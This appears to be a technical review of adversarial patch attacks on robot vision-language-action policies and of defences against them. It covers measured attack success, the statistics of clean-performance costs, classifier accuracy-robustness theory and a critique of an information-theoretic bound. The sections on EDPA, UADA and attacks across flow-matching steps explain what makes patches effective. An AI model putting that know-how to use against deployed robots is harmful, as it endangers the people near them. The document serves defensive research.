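EDPA did less harm to pi-0.5 than random noise did, which means that the attack failed. Its result is therefore not evidence of robustness, although pi-0.5 would have seemed almost immune if EDPA had been the only attack tested.

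The UADA average for pi-0.5 hides large differences between random starts. On Spatial, the three starts gave a mean of 34.7% with a standard deviation of 46.2 percentage points, which would result if one start broke every task and the other two broke about 2% each. The mean describes an attacker who picks one start at random, but an attacker can try several and keep the best patch.

Tae and Lee explain why attacking more of the ten flow-matching steps makes a patch weaker. An attacker who adds up the objectives for several steps also adds up their gradients, and a pixel change that helps at one step may hurt at another. They measured how much of the gradient survives:

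survival ratio = length of the summed gradient ÷ sum of the separate lengths

The survival ratio is 1 if all the gradients point the same way and 0 if they cancel. The cosine between the gradients for the first and last steps was about −0.35. Two gradients of equal length at that angle have a survival ratio of 0.57, and the measured ratio for all ten steps was 0.45. A patch optimised on all ten steps made only 14.9% of tasks fail. Removing the conflicting parts of the gradients raised this to 30.9%, while a patch optimised on the first step alone made nearly all tasks fail.

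The strength of the attack matters as much as its design. Tae and Lee limited how far each pixel of the patch could move from its starting colour. When the limit was 5% of the brightness range, at most 8.2% of tasks failed. When it was 10%, 97% failed. A defence that halved a patch's effect could therefore look almost perfect in one test but useless against a patch twice as strong.

These results weaken the evidence for defences on pi-0. Encoder fine-tuning and SN-TRV each recovered more than 80% of the success that pi-0 lost to EDPA, but the undefended policy still completed half of its Goal tasks under that attack. Zhang and colleagues did not test either defence with DRIFT.

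### How small a clean cost 500 runs can detect

Each run either succeeds or fails, so a measured success rate varies by chance. If two policies both have a true success rate near p, and each completes n independent runs, the difference between their measured rates has a standard error of

standard error = √(2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

In 95% of experiments, the measured difference in success rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true difference. With 500 runs per policy and a success rate near 95%, the standard error is √(2 × 0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 500) = 1.4 points, so the margin of error is ±2.7 points. The margin is ±5.0 points for success rates near 80% and ±6.2 points for those near 50%. With only 100 runs per policy, the margin for success rates near 95% is ±6.0 points.

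A clean cost of one point is therefore invisible in a single suite. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from p₁ to p₂, each policy needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a drop in success rate from 95% to 94% takes about 8,100 runs for each policy (7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0564) ÷ 0.0001), which is 16 times the usual number.

Small drops in clean success are easier to detect when results are combined across suites and policies. In the transfer study, fine-tuning the encoder on the task itself lowered clean success in all six combinations of policy and suite, by between 0.6 and 2.8 points. No single drop is distinguishable from zero, but if fine-tuning made no difference, the chance of seeing a drop in all six would be 1 in 64. The average drop is 1.7 points, with a margin of ±1.8. Fine-tuning probably does lower clean success slightly, but an average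 drop of five points across these combinations is unlikely.

A cheaper improvement is to compare the two policies from identical starting states. Some starts are hard for any policy, and an unmatched comparison counts their difficulty as noise. In a matched comparison, runs that both policies complete or both fail cancel out, leaving only the runs on which they disagree:

difference = (runs only the undefended policy completes − runs only the defended one completes) ÷ n

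standard error ≈ √(number of disagreements) ÷ n

If two policies each succeed on 95% of starts and their outcomes are independent, one would succeed where the other fails on 9.5% of starts. If running both from matched starts cut this to 3%, the margin of error on the difference in their success rates over 500 starts would shrink from ±2.7 to ±1.5 points. Detecting a one-point drop would then take about 2,350 pairs of runs.

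*Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) shows how clear a paired comparison can be. It tested pairs of policies on the same 1,506 tasks from LIBERO-Plus, with one run per task. When the camera had moved, one new policy succeeded on 71 tasks that its baseline failed, and the baseline succeeded on 9 that the new policy failed. If the two were equally good, those 80 disagreements would split roughly 40 to 40, give or take 9, so chance can't plausibly explain the result. Another pair split 31 to 28, a difference that chance could easily produce.

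LIBERO comes with predefined starting states, so many defence experiments probably already contain matched pairs, meaning runs with and without the defence from the same start. On clean inputs, the failure rates with and without SARF differ by 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4 points on the four suites. The rates are all multiples of 0.2%, which suggests 500 runs per suite. If those runs were independent, differences this small on all four suites would occur less than once in a thousand experiments. A likely explanation is that both policies failed from mostly the same starts. Publishing the paired results would show whether they did, and would give a much tighter margin of error without new runs.

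Neither method covers the variation between training runs. Training again with the same recipe gives a different encoder, and a margin calculated from one encoder's runs doesn't include that difference. The spreads reported in the papers can also understate the uncertainty. Xu and colleagues report a clean failure rate of 49.0 ± 0.3% on Long after fine-tuning, from three random seeds of 500 runs each. With independent runs, the rate for each seed would vary by about 2.2 percentage points, so the close agreement between the three seeds may be partly luck.

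### Baselines that move

A defence's clean cost is the difference between the undefended and defended policies' scores on clean inputs, so any error in the undefended score changes the cost by the same amount. This is why the average clean cost of encoder fine-tuning on OpenVLA is 1.5 points in the paper by Xu and colleagues but 3.6 points when calculated with the SARF paper's new run of the undefended policy.

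| Suite | Fine-tuned | Undefended, Xu and colleagues | Undefended, SARF paper | Clean cost, first baseline | Clean cost, second baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 17.9 | 14.1 | 14.2 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| Object | 17.3 | 12.0 | 11.6 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| Goal | 22.8 | 26.9 | 20.8 | −4.1 | 2.0 |
| Long | 49.0 | 48.1 | 46.2 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| Average | 26.8 | 25.3 | 23.2 | 1.5 | 3.6 |

*OpenVLA's clean failure rates in percent, and the clean costs in points that follow from them.*

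About three quarters of the gap between the two averages comes from Goal, where the undefended runs differ by 6.1 points, more than chance would normally produce with this many runs. The second baseline is closer to the 76.5% average success that Kim and colleagues reported for OpenVLA, which makes a cost of 3.6 points somewhat more believable than 1.5.

The choice of baseline affects small costs far more than large recoveries. Under EDPA, the fine-tuned policy succeeds in 34.2% of runs and the undefended policy in none, so fine-tuning recovers 46% of the first baseline's success rate (34.2 ÷ 74.7) and 45% of the second's (34.2 ÷ 76.8).

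Baselines for pi-0 vary even more. Its success rate on Long without an attack is 59.2% in the paper by Xu and colleagues, 58.0% in the SARF paper, 81.0% in the transfer study, 85% in the paper by Wang, Li and Xu, and 87.0% in the paper by Tae and Lee. Sampling error could explain the differences among the last three, but not the gap of more than 20 points between them and the first two. The SARF paper and the transfer study differ by 23 points, although they came from the same group three months apart.

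Evaluation details could be responsible. Tae and Lee let the simulation settle for ten steps, shrink a 256-pixel image to 224 pixels, and have pi-0 carry out five actions before it processes another image. To run OpenVLA properly, Tai had to match the official starting states, the gripper's sign convention, a 180-degree image rotation and a particular resizing method. A mismatch in any of these could lower a good policy's success rate.

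### A claim of 10 to 50% recovered for 5 to 15% lost

According to Tai's introduction, adversarial fine-tuning "typically restores 10–50% of the lost robustness" but loses 5 to 15% of clean accuracy. A reader could easily take these figures for a summary of the field.

The sentence has no citation. Three papers are cited just before it for a different claim, and at least two of them could not have supplied the numbers. Wang, Han and colleagues tested image filters, not fine-tuning. Kim, Park and colleagues trained a policy on altered images but did not report task success or a separate error for clean images. The third paper, by Yan and colleagues, examines attacks on images and instructions together. Tai does not cite Xu and colleagues, who had published measurements of this kind seven months earlier.

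Tai's own experiments don't contain the numbers either. Tai tested one adversarially trained version of OpenVLA, but scored it in units of information, as part of the paper's theorem, rather than by task success. The only full task runs use the undefended policy, with six runs per condition. Six successes out of six are compatible with any true success rate above about 54%.

Another figure is doubtful. Tai says that Wang, Han and colleagues found that a pixel perturbation of 16/255 cut OpenVLA's success from 95% to under 5%. But their attacks were patches, and their undefended OpenVLA succeeded in 76.5% of clean runs, not 95%.

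The published measurements look rather different from Tai's ranges.

| Defence and policy | Attack | Recovered share | Clean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder fine-tuning, OpenVLA (Xu and colleagues) | EDPA, fixed | 46% | 1.5 ± 1.5 |
| The same, with the SARF paper's baseline | AGSD, fixed | 4% | 3.6 ± 2.1 |
| Encoder fine-tuning, OpenVLA, Goal and Long (transfer study) | EDPA, fixed | 66% | 2.4 ± 4.0 |
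| Encoder fine-tuning, OpenVLA-OFT, Goal and Long (transfer study) | EDPA, re-optimised | 61% | 0.7 ± 1.9 |
| Encoder fine-tuning, pi-0, Goal and Long (transfer study) | EDPA, fixed | 86% | 2.0 ± 2.9 |
| Encoder fine-tuning, diffusion policy, can task (Jiang) | Published patch, fixed | 44% | 1.5 ± 2.9 |
| SARF, OpenVLA | AGSD, re-optimised | 93% | 0.3 ± 2.5 |
| SN-TRV, OpenVLA-OFT, Goal and Long | EDPA, re-optimised | 60% | 0.4 ± 1.9 |
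| RobustVLA, pi-0 (Guo and colleagues) | 17 disturbances, no optimised image attack | 42% | 0.5 ± 1.3 |
| Joint-sensor check, OpenVLA (Wang, Li and Xu) | UADA, fixed | 94% | 0.0 ± 6.3 |

*Recovered shares and clean costs, in points, averaged over the four LIBERO suites unless the row names others. The margins are 95% intervals that treat runs as independent, and assume 500 runs per suite for SARF and RobustVLA. Where the attack is marked "fixed", the paper does not describe re-optimising it against that defence.*

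Every measured cost is below five points, though some margins of error extend above that. Recovery ranges from 4% to 94% and depends at least as much on the attack as on the defence, so a single range such as "10 to 50%" cannot describe it.

Costs of 5 to 15 points do occur elsewhere. When Schlarmann and colleagues trained the image encoder of a vision-language model against pixel perturbations, the model's average score on clean images fell by 5 or 11 points, depending on the training strength, and the training recovered 25% or 34% of the points lost to the attack. Both pairs of numbers fit Tai's ranges well. Tai's paper is about pixel perturbations, while nearly all the attacks in the table are patches, so the statement may still be right for robot policies under perturbations of the whole image, but no result in the table tests this.

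### What clean success on LIBERO leaves out

A clean cost measured on LIBERO, however accurately, applies only to LIBERO's own scenes and camera positions. Policies with similar scores there can behave very differently elsewhere. *ΔWAM* (2026) presents a policy that succeeds in 98.2% of ordinary LIBERO runs, 87.8% of runs on LIBERO-Plus, and 60.9% when only the camera has moved. *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models* (2026) compares two versions of a policy, with and without a wrist camera, which succeed in 98.5% and 93.2% of ordinary runs. When the outside camera is moved, their success rates fall to 79.5% and 26.0%, and the gap between them grows from about five points to more than fifty.

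Fine-tuning a policy to defend it can change which camera it relies on. *AnyCamVLA* found that pi-0.5's success on Long dropped to 49.0% when the outside camera moved and to 28.6% when the wrist camera did. A defended policy that relies more on its wrist camera might therefore do as well as before on LIBERO but much worse once that camera is knocked out of position. There is some basis for this concern, as Zhang and colleagues cite research in the transfer study on "view collapse" in adversarially trained policies with several cameras. Running the defended and undefended policies on LIBERO-Plus without any attack would measure this hidden loss in performance.

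A defence also appears to reduce clean performance more on tasks outside its training, as the larger losses from the Spatial update on Goal and Long suggest. Most published figures miss this effect because researchers usually train and test LIBERO policies on the same suite. A general-purpose robot would spend much of its time on tasks that its defence training had never covered, and it could lose skills that no LIBERO suite measures.

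Success rates also don't measure speed. A policy that hesitates or needs three attempts at a grasp scores the same as one that works smoothly, provided it finishes within the step limit. Computing delays don't show up in the score either, because LIBERO's scenes are static. Researchers could measure both kinds of slowdown by recording the average number of steps and the computing time per action during the runs they already do.

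Success rates also count all failures equally. Tae and Lee examined five attacked runs of pi-0 and found that the gripper closed within the first seven steps, long before the arm was near an object. The arm then travelled about 40 centimetres with its gripper shut. If a defence lowers the success rate on clean inputs by two percentage points, it matters whether the robot stops short of an object or sweeps across the table in those extra failures, but the success rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

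Comparing actions directly would pick up some of these changes with far fewer runs. Tae and Lee measured how far a patch moves each predicted action from the one the policy would have chosen without it, as a percentage of the largest possible deviation. The same calculation could compare the defended and undefended policies on clean images, and would detect a much smaller shift than 500 successes and failures can. It would not show whether the shift does harm. In Tae and Lee's tests, random noise moved pi-0's actions by 3.6% and made 3.7% of tasks fail, while UADA moved pi-0.5's actions by 3.9% and made 30.5% fail.

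## When image classifiers must trade accuracy for robustness

The losses in performance that robot defences cause on clean inputs are mostly small and uncertain, so we can't tell from them whether a robust policy has to do worse on those inputs. The belief that it must comes from research on image classifiers, mostly published between 2018 and 2020.

A claim that the trade-off is "inherent" can mean that no classifier could be both accurate and robust on a task, even with unlimited data. It can also mean that such a classifier exists but no training method could learn it from the available data, or that the data are sufficient but current training methods fail to find it. More demonstrations would help a robot's developer if the problem is too little data, and a better loss function would help if the problem is the training method. Neither would help if no policy can be both accurate and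 robust.

### A task where no classifier can have both

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task of the impossible kind. A classifier receives a list of numbers, or features, and must decide whether the label behind them is +1 or −1. One feature is strong but imperfect, and the other d features are weak:

strong feature = label with probability p, otherwise −label

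weak feature = η × label + random noise with standard deviation 1

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the correct sign about 51% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 reduces the noise's standard deviation to 1 ÷ √10,000 = 0.01, so the average's expected value is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and the average has the correct sign 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for ordinary accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

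Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06. This barely affects the strong feature, which is always 1 or −1. But it can move the centre of every weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03 when the label is +1, and from −0.03 to 0.03 when the label is −1. The average of the weak features then has the correct sign only 0.1% of the time.

Combining the two kinds of feature more cleverly does not solve the problem. Tsipras and colleagues proved that for any classifier

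accuracy under attack ≤ p ÷ (1 − p) × clean error

With p = 0.95, the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one with 96% clean accuracy can be at most 76% accurate.

The 19% follows from counting. In 5% of clean inputs, the strong feature is wrong and the weak ones point to the correct label. A classifier that is wrong on only 1% of all inputs must follow the weak features in at least four fifths of these cases. After the attack, 95% of inputs look exactly like those cases, but now the strong feature is correct. The classifier cannot distinguish the two, so it still follows the weak features at least four fifths of the time. It is therefore right on at most one fifth of the 95%, which is 19% of all inputs.

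A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack. Full robustness therefore lowers clean accuracy by about five points here. More data would not reduce this loss, because the argument does not depend on how the classifier learned.

### Splitting the error in two

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, a different group from the one behind SARF, divided a classifier's error under attack into two parts:

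error under attack = clean error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right when clean but that lie close enough to its decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. The equation holds because the attacker may also leave an input unchanged, so every error on a clean input also counts as an error under attack. It may not hold for the attacks measured on robots, which sometimes turned a failure into a success.

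A line divided into stripes of width ε, with alternating labels, illustrates the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The best ordinary classifier makes no errors on clean inputs. But every point lies within ε of a stripe with the other label, so an attacker who can move points by ε can make this classifier fail every time. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

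The TRADES training method has one loss term for each part of the error. One term penalises wrong answers on clean images, and the other penalises the largest change an attacker can cause in the prediction. A setting controls the balance between them. Encoder fine-tuning for robots has a similar two-part loss.

The equation alone does not establish a trade-off, since both parts could be zero. Whether they can be depends on the task.

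### When the classes are too far apart to confuse

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued that photographs are unlike the stripes. They measured the distance between images with different labels as the largest difference in any one pixel value. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the closest two training images from different classes were 0.212 of the brightness range apart. The usual attack on CIFAR-10 changes each pixel by at most 0.031, or 8/255. On all four datasets they examined, the smallest distance was at least three times the usual epsilon, after they removed a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels.

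If images from different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and still resist every perturbation smaller than r. One way is to pick the class whose nearest possible member is closest to the image. Suppose an attacker moves a picture of a cat by less than r. Every picture of a dog was at least 2r away, so the altered picture is more than r from any dog but less than r from the original cat, and the classifier still answers "cat".

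This argument does not apply to the task of Tsipras and colleagues, where the classes overlap because the strong feature sometimes indicates the wrong class and the noise in the weak features is unbounded.

Yang and colleagues point out that their theorem covers all possible images, but they could measure only those in the datasets. There is also some evidence that pixel distance overstates how far apart the classes are, because a picture of a horse can apparently stop looking like a horse long before its pixels match those of any other animal in the dataset. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people CIFAR-10 images attacked within the same 8/255 limit. From this small study, they estimated that about 10% of the attacked images no longer fit their original label.

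Even where an accurate and robust classifier exists, training may not find it. Yang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, and it correctly classified 98.9% of clean training images but 84.5% of clean test images. Ordinary training gave 100% and 93.8%. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, is a standard way to reduce such overfitting. On photographs of house numbers, adding dropout to TRADES raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. Part of the loss in clean accuracy was therefore due to the training method. Ordinary training with dropout still gave higher clean accuracy, at 96.7%.

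### Too little data

Overfitting of this kind suggests a shortage of data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that robust learning can require far more examples than ordinary learning. In their task, each class is a cloud of points with d coordinates, and one example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. To reach the same accuracy under attack, any learning algorithm needs a number of examples that grows roughly as

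ε² × √d

A classifier trained on one example slightly misestimates every coordinate of the cloud's centre. These errors mostly cancel on a clean input, but an attacker can change the input so that they add up.

Robust accuracy does not always require extra data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied a task in which every input coordinate is +1 or −1. A classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of these values needs no more examples for robust accuracy than for clean accuracy.

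*Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) connects this result to separated classes. Even if a straight boundary separates two classes widely enough that the attack cannot push an example across it, the number of examples needed for robust learning can grow with the number of dimensions, while the number needed for ordinary learning does not. An accurate, robust classifier can therefore exist, as Yang and colleagues proved, but be impossible to learn from the available data.

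None of this explains why clean accuracy should fall. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, explained this with a model that predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose the model takes three numbers and the true weights are (1, 0, 2). The only training example is (0, 0, 1), with the answer 2. Many sets of weights fit this example, and training picks the smallest, (0, 0, 2).

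Now add a second, perfectly correct example, (1, 1, 0) with the answer 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples are (0.5, 0.5, 2). The first weight has improved, but the second has become worse. If the second input varies more than the first in real data, with a variance of 9 against 1, the average squared error changes as follows:

before: 1 × 1² + 9 × 0² = 1

after: 1 × 0.5² + 9 × 0.5² = 2.5

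The extra data made the model worse, even though the data were correct and a perfect model exists. One more example, such as (1, 0, 0) with the answer 1, would determine all three weights and remove the error. Attacked training images can make a model worse in a similar way if there are too few ordinary examples to determine the rest of the model. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training shrank as the training set grew.

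Raghunathan and colleagues reduced the loss of accuracy on clean images with robust self-training, a method from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) and other work of that year. An ordinary classifier first labels a large set of unlabelled images. A second classifier then trains on clean and attacked versions of both these images and the original ones. For linear models, they proved that one version of this method never increases clean error, and that error under attack is no higher than clean error.

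| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| Adversarial | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| TRADES | 84.0 | 55.4 |
| Ordinary, with 500,000 unlabelled images | 96.4 | 0.3 |
| Adversarial, with the same images | 91.8 | 58.5 |
| TRADES, with the same images | 89.7 | 63.1 |

*Accuracy in percent, from Raghunathan and colleagues.*

The unlabelled images raised both scores for both robust methods. They also raised ordinary training's clean accuracy, to 96.4%, which is the fair baseline for the last two rows. Those rows are 4.6 and 6.7 points below it. The loss of clean accuracy also depends on the type of attack. When the attacker could only rotate and shift the images, adversarial training did not lower clean accuracy (95.0%, against 94.6% for ordinary training).

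Researchers are still developing both lines of theory. *Robust Alignment* (2026) builds on the sample-size results of Schmidt and colleagues. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies models that learn a new task from examples in their input. It proves that the trade-off can persist even with infinitely many training tasks and examples, so for some kinds of data, more samples cannot remove it.

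### Adversarial training that raised clean accuracy

Adversarial training does not always lower clean accuracy. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) suspected that treating clean and attacked images alike hurts a network's performance. Many networks rescale their internal values using the average and spread of those values over a batch of images, and attacked images shift these statistics. Their method, AdvProp, keeps separate statistics for clean and attacked images but uses the same weights for both everywhere else. After training, the developer discards the statistics for attacked images.

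On ImageNet, AdvProp raised the accuracy of a large network, EfficientNet-B7, from 84.5% to 85.2%. For four sizes of an older design, ResNet, training on clean and attacked images with shared statistics lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 to 3.2 points, while AdvProp raised it by 0.4 to 0.8. Both methods used the same data and networks, so the loss came from the training method. Training first on attacked images and then on clean ones, as STRONG-VLA later did for robots, raised EfficientNet-B7's accuracy by 0.3 points over ordinary training but lowered a smaller version's by 0.2.

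Gan, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Adversarial Training for Vision-and-Language Representation Learning*, found similar gains for models that answer questions about pictures. Their method, VILLA, perturbs the vectors for image regions and words instead of the pixels. It raised a large model's score from 74.0 to 74.9 on one question-answering test and from 62.8 to 65.7 on a harder one that requires common sense. When they fine-tuned another model this way, its accuracy fell on the training data and rose on new data, so the perturbations reduced overfitting.

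A defence must preserve accuracy under attack as well as on clean inputs. Both groups used attacks to improve clean accuracy, and their main experiments did not measure accuracy under an optimised attack. Most of the AdvProp experiments used mild perturbations of at most 4/255. The experiments show that training on attacked inputs need not reduce clean accuracy, but they do not show that a highly robust model can match the best clean accuracy.

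### The gap in 2026

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust classifiers published up to 2024 with ordinary ones. The table shows the gap in clean accuracy only for classifiers where an ordinary network of exactly the same design has a published clean accuracy.

| Dataset and attack limit | Mean clean accuracy | Mean accuracy under attack | Mean clean gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 87.5 | 53.4 | 7.9 |
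| CIFAR-10, total change of 0.5 | 91.8 | 76.4 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 66.6 | 32.1 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 73.1 | 46.7 | 8.5 |

*Accuracy in percent and gaps in points, from Bunzel. The accuracies are averages over all robust classifiers in each row. "Total change" is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes.*

The averages include many old and weak defences. The most robust CIFAR-10 model reaches 93.6% accuracy on clean images and 75.3% under attack. Its clean accuracy is about two points below the 95% to 96% of ordinary networks of a similar type, though the best ordinary classifier of any type reaches 99.5%. Robustness may reduce clean accuracy by more than two points, because leading robust models often train on millions of synthetic images that the older baselines did not have.

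Larger models and more data are unlikely, on their own, to close the gap between accuracy on clean images and accuracy under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on up to 300 million synthetic images, and their best model was 74% accurate under attack. Their projections level off near 90%, about where they estimate people would score on the same images. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ calculations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) studied models that mostly had not been trained to resist attacks in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. They found that ten times more data reduced the attacks' success rate by 3.2% on average, and a model ten times larger reduced it by 13.4%. The quality of the data also matters, since DINOv2, which is part of OpenVLA's encoder, was more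 robust than some models trained on far more images.

Perturbation size also makes a large difference. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trained each model for a range of attack strengths. On CIFAR-10, the larger of two networks was 94.2% accurate on clean images, 89.0% at a perturbation size of 1/255 and 48.3% at 8/255. Giving clean images more weight in training raised its clean accuracy by 0.4 points and lowered its accuracy at 8/255 by 1.6. In the smaller network, the same change raised both, by 0.7 and 1.4 points, so a trade-off in one network may be absent in another trained the same way.

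### Which conditions hold for robots

In both impossible tasks, the attacker can turn one clean input into another that needs a different answer. The equivalent for a robot is an attacked view of one scene that looks exactly like a clean view of another scene, when no single action would work in both scenes.

Tolerance in the robot's actions makes such conflicts rarer. Suppose a gripper can pick up a mug if it closes within 1 centimetre of the centre, and an attack can make the mug appear 1.5 centimetres to the left. The policy cannot distinguish the real position from the false one, but if it aims halfway between them, it misses the centre by only 0.75 centimetres in either case. A classifier must choose one label, so it cannot compromise in this way. If the attack can shift the mug's apparent position by 3 centimetres, no single aim works for both positions. Even with the 1.5-centimetre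 shift, aiming halfway uses up three quarters of the tolerance on clean inputs, so another small error may spoil the grasp.

Patches can also hide what the robot needs to see. Suppose a bowl is equally likely to be on the left or the right of a table, and a patch covers both places. The two patched images are identical, so with one camera and one attempt, no policy can reach for the correct side more than half the time. The same policy can still succeed every time on clean images, where the bowl is visible, if it guesses only when there is a patch. Hidden information therefore limits success under attack but does not by itself lower clean success. Defences that detect a patch before repairing the image try to exploit this.

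Some loss of success on clean inputs becomes unavoidable again if the patch can pass for part of an ordinary scene. For example, a picture of a second robot arm might fool a policy that sometimes works beside a real one. The loss is unavoidable only on clean images that an attacker could also have produced. If such images occur in 1% of clean runs, the unavoidable drop in clean success is at most one percentage point.

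The proof by Tsipras and colleagues also depends on the attacker's ability to change every weak feature. Suppose the attacker could instead overwrite only a visible block of 500 of the 10,000 features, or 5%, which is about the share of an image that a typical patch covers. A classifier could ignore the block, average the other 9,500 features and still be right 99.8% of the time. Without a block, it would use all the features and lose no accuracy. Pixel perturbations are closer to the task in the proof, because they affect the whole image and leave no obvious mark. An unavoidable loss of clean accuracy is therefore more plausible for pixel perturbations than for patches, but nearly all the measurements on robots are for patches.

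Robots seem to have less training data than image classifiers. Guo and colleagues trained their physical robot on 25 demonstrations per task, while CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. Schmidt and colleagues' results suggest that a robust policy could need many more demonstrations than an ordinary one. But robustness doesn't always lower clean accuracy when data are scarce. Tsipras and colleagues found that with few training images, adversarial training *raised* clean accuracy, especially on handwritten digits, and lowered it only once there were more. For robots, the obvious test is to vary the number of demonstrations and measure how much the defence lowers clean success each time. We can't tell from Guo and colleagues' robot trials, because clean success was already perfect with 25 demonstrations.

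Developers could fine-tune the encoder on more data without anyone steering the robot through more demonstrations. Fine-tuning needs only camera images, such as footage from new rooms. The original encoder supplies the targets, much as an ordinary classifier supplies the labels in robust self-training.

The training method also matters for robots. Removing feature anchoring from SARF made OpenVLA less robust and much worse on clean inputs, so the drop in clean performance in that case came from the training loss.

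## An information bound for robot policies, and what it proves

For image classifiers, robustness requires a loss of clean accuracy on some tasks but not others, depending on the data. Tai looked for a limit that would hold for every VLA, task and attack, and in May 2026 published a theorem that bounds the sum of a policy's capability and robustness. The theorem is correct, but it does not show that a more robust policy has to do worse on clean inputs.

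### Capability and robustness as information

Tai measures both properties as information. The entropy of a random quantity A is

H(A) = − sum over all values of probability × log(probability)

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. A fair coin toss has an entropy of log 2, or 0.69 nats, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero. OpenVLA outputs seven tokens with 256 possible values each, so the entropy of its actions is at most 7 × log 256 = 38.8 nats.

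The mutual information between A and B is the amount by which knowing B reduces the uncertainty about A:

I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A given B)

It is zero if A and B are independent, and equals H(A) if B determines A completely.

Write X for a clean image, δ for the attacker's perturbation and X′ for the attacked image, X + δ. Let A* be the expert's action in the demonstration, A the policy's action on the clean image, and A′ its action on the attacked one. Tai defines

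capability = I(A*; A)

robustness = I(A; A′) − I(A; δ)

Robustness is therefore the information about the clean action that survives in the attacked action, minus whatever the perturbation itself reveals about the clean action. Tai subtracts the second part so that a policy cannot earn credit by copying the perturbation into its actions. The theorem is

capability + robustness ≤ H(A*) + I(X; X′)

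Tai calls the right-hand side the budget, and the unused part of it the slack. The proof has three steps:

1. Nothing can provide more information about the expert's action than that action contains, so I(A*; A) ≤ H(A*).
2. Processing data cannot add information. The policy calculates A from X alone and A′ from X′ alone, so I(A; A′) ≤ I(X; X′).
3. Mutual information is never negative, so −I(A; δ) ≤ 0.

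Adding the three inequalities gives the theorem. Tai concludes that "any architectural change must trade capability against robustness within a fixed budget".

### Two separate ceilings

This conclusion does not follow, because the first step limits capability and the other two limit robustness, each independently of the other. If capability can be at most 3 and robustness at most 5, their sum is at most 8, but a policy can still have both 3 and 5. A trade-off would require a joint limit below 8. For example, if the sum could not exceed 6, a policy with a capability of 3 could have a robustness of at most 3.

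In Tai's example, the correct action is to repeat the observation, the attack is random noise that does not depend on the observation, and the policy copies whatever it observes. Its capability is H(A*) and its robustness is I(X; X′), the largest possible value of each. Tai uses this policy to show that the bound is attainable, but it also shows that one policy can maximise both capability and robustness.

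Tai also writes that a gain in one term must reduce either the other term or the slack. This is true of any inequality of this form, and reducing the slack does not harm the robot.

If anything, these definitions tie robustness and capability together. Robustness, I(A; A′), cannot exceed H(A), the entropy of the policy's clean actions, so a robot that makes the same movement whatever it sees has a robustness of zero, even though no attack can affect it. High scores for robustness and capability both require varied actions. Tai checked 144 combinations of policy, suite, attack strength and random seed, and measured robustness stayed below the entropy of the actions in all of them, as it must for any policy.

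### A policy that survives every attack and scores zero

This measure of robustness can be far from task success. Suppose an object is at +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the robot must reach for the correct side. The policy uses only the sign of the object's position. An attack shifts the apparent position by 0.5 towards the centre, to +0.5 or −0.5. The sign stays the same, so the robot still reaches for the correct side every time.

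The attacked action determines the clean action, so I(A; A′) is 0.69 nats. But the shift is −0.5 when the object is at +1 and +0.5 when it is at −1. The shift therefore also determines the clean action, so I(A; δ) is 0.69 nats too, and robustness is 0.69 − 0.69 = 0.

| Policy | Attack | Capability | Robustness | Correct, clean | Correct, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the sign | 0.5 towards the centre | 0.69 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
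| Reads the sign | Moves the object to the other side | 0.69 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Reads the sign | 0.5 left or right at random | 0.69 | 0.69 | 100% | 100% |
| Does the opposite | 0.5 towards the centre | 0.69 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Always reaches right | Any of these | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

*Capability and robustness in nats, calculated from Tai's definitions.*

A policy that withstands every attack can therefore have the same robustness as one that fails every time. Mutual information measures whether one action can be worked out from another, not whether the two match. For the same reason, a policy that always does the opposite of the expert has full capability. Under the random shift, the sign policy reaches both ceilings at once.

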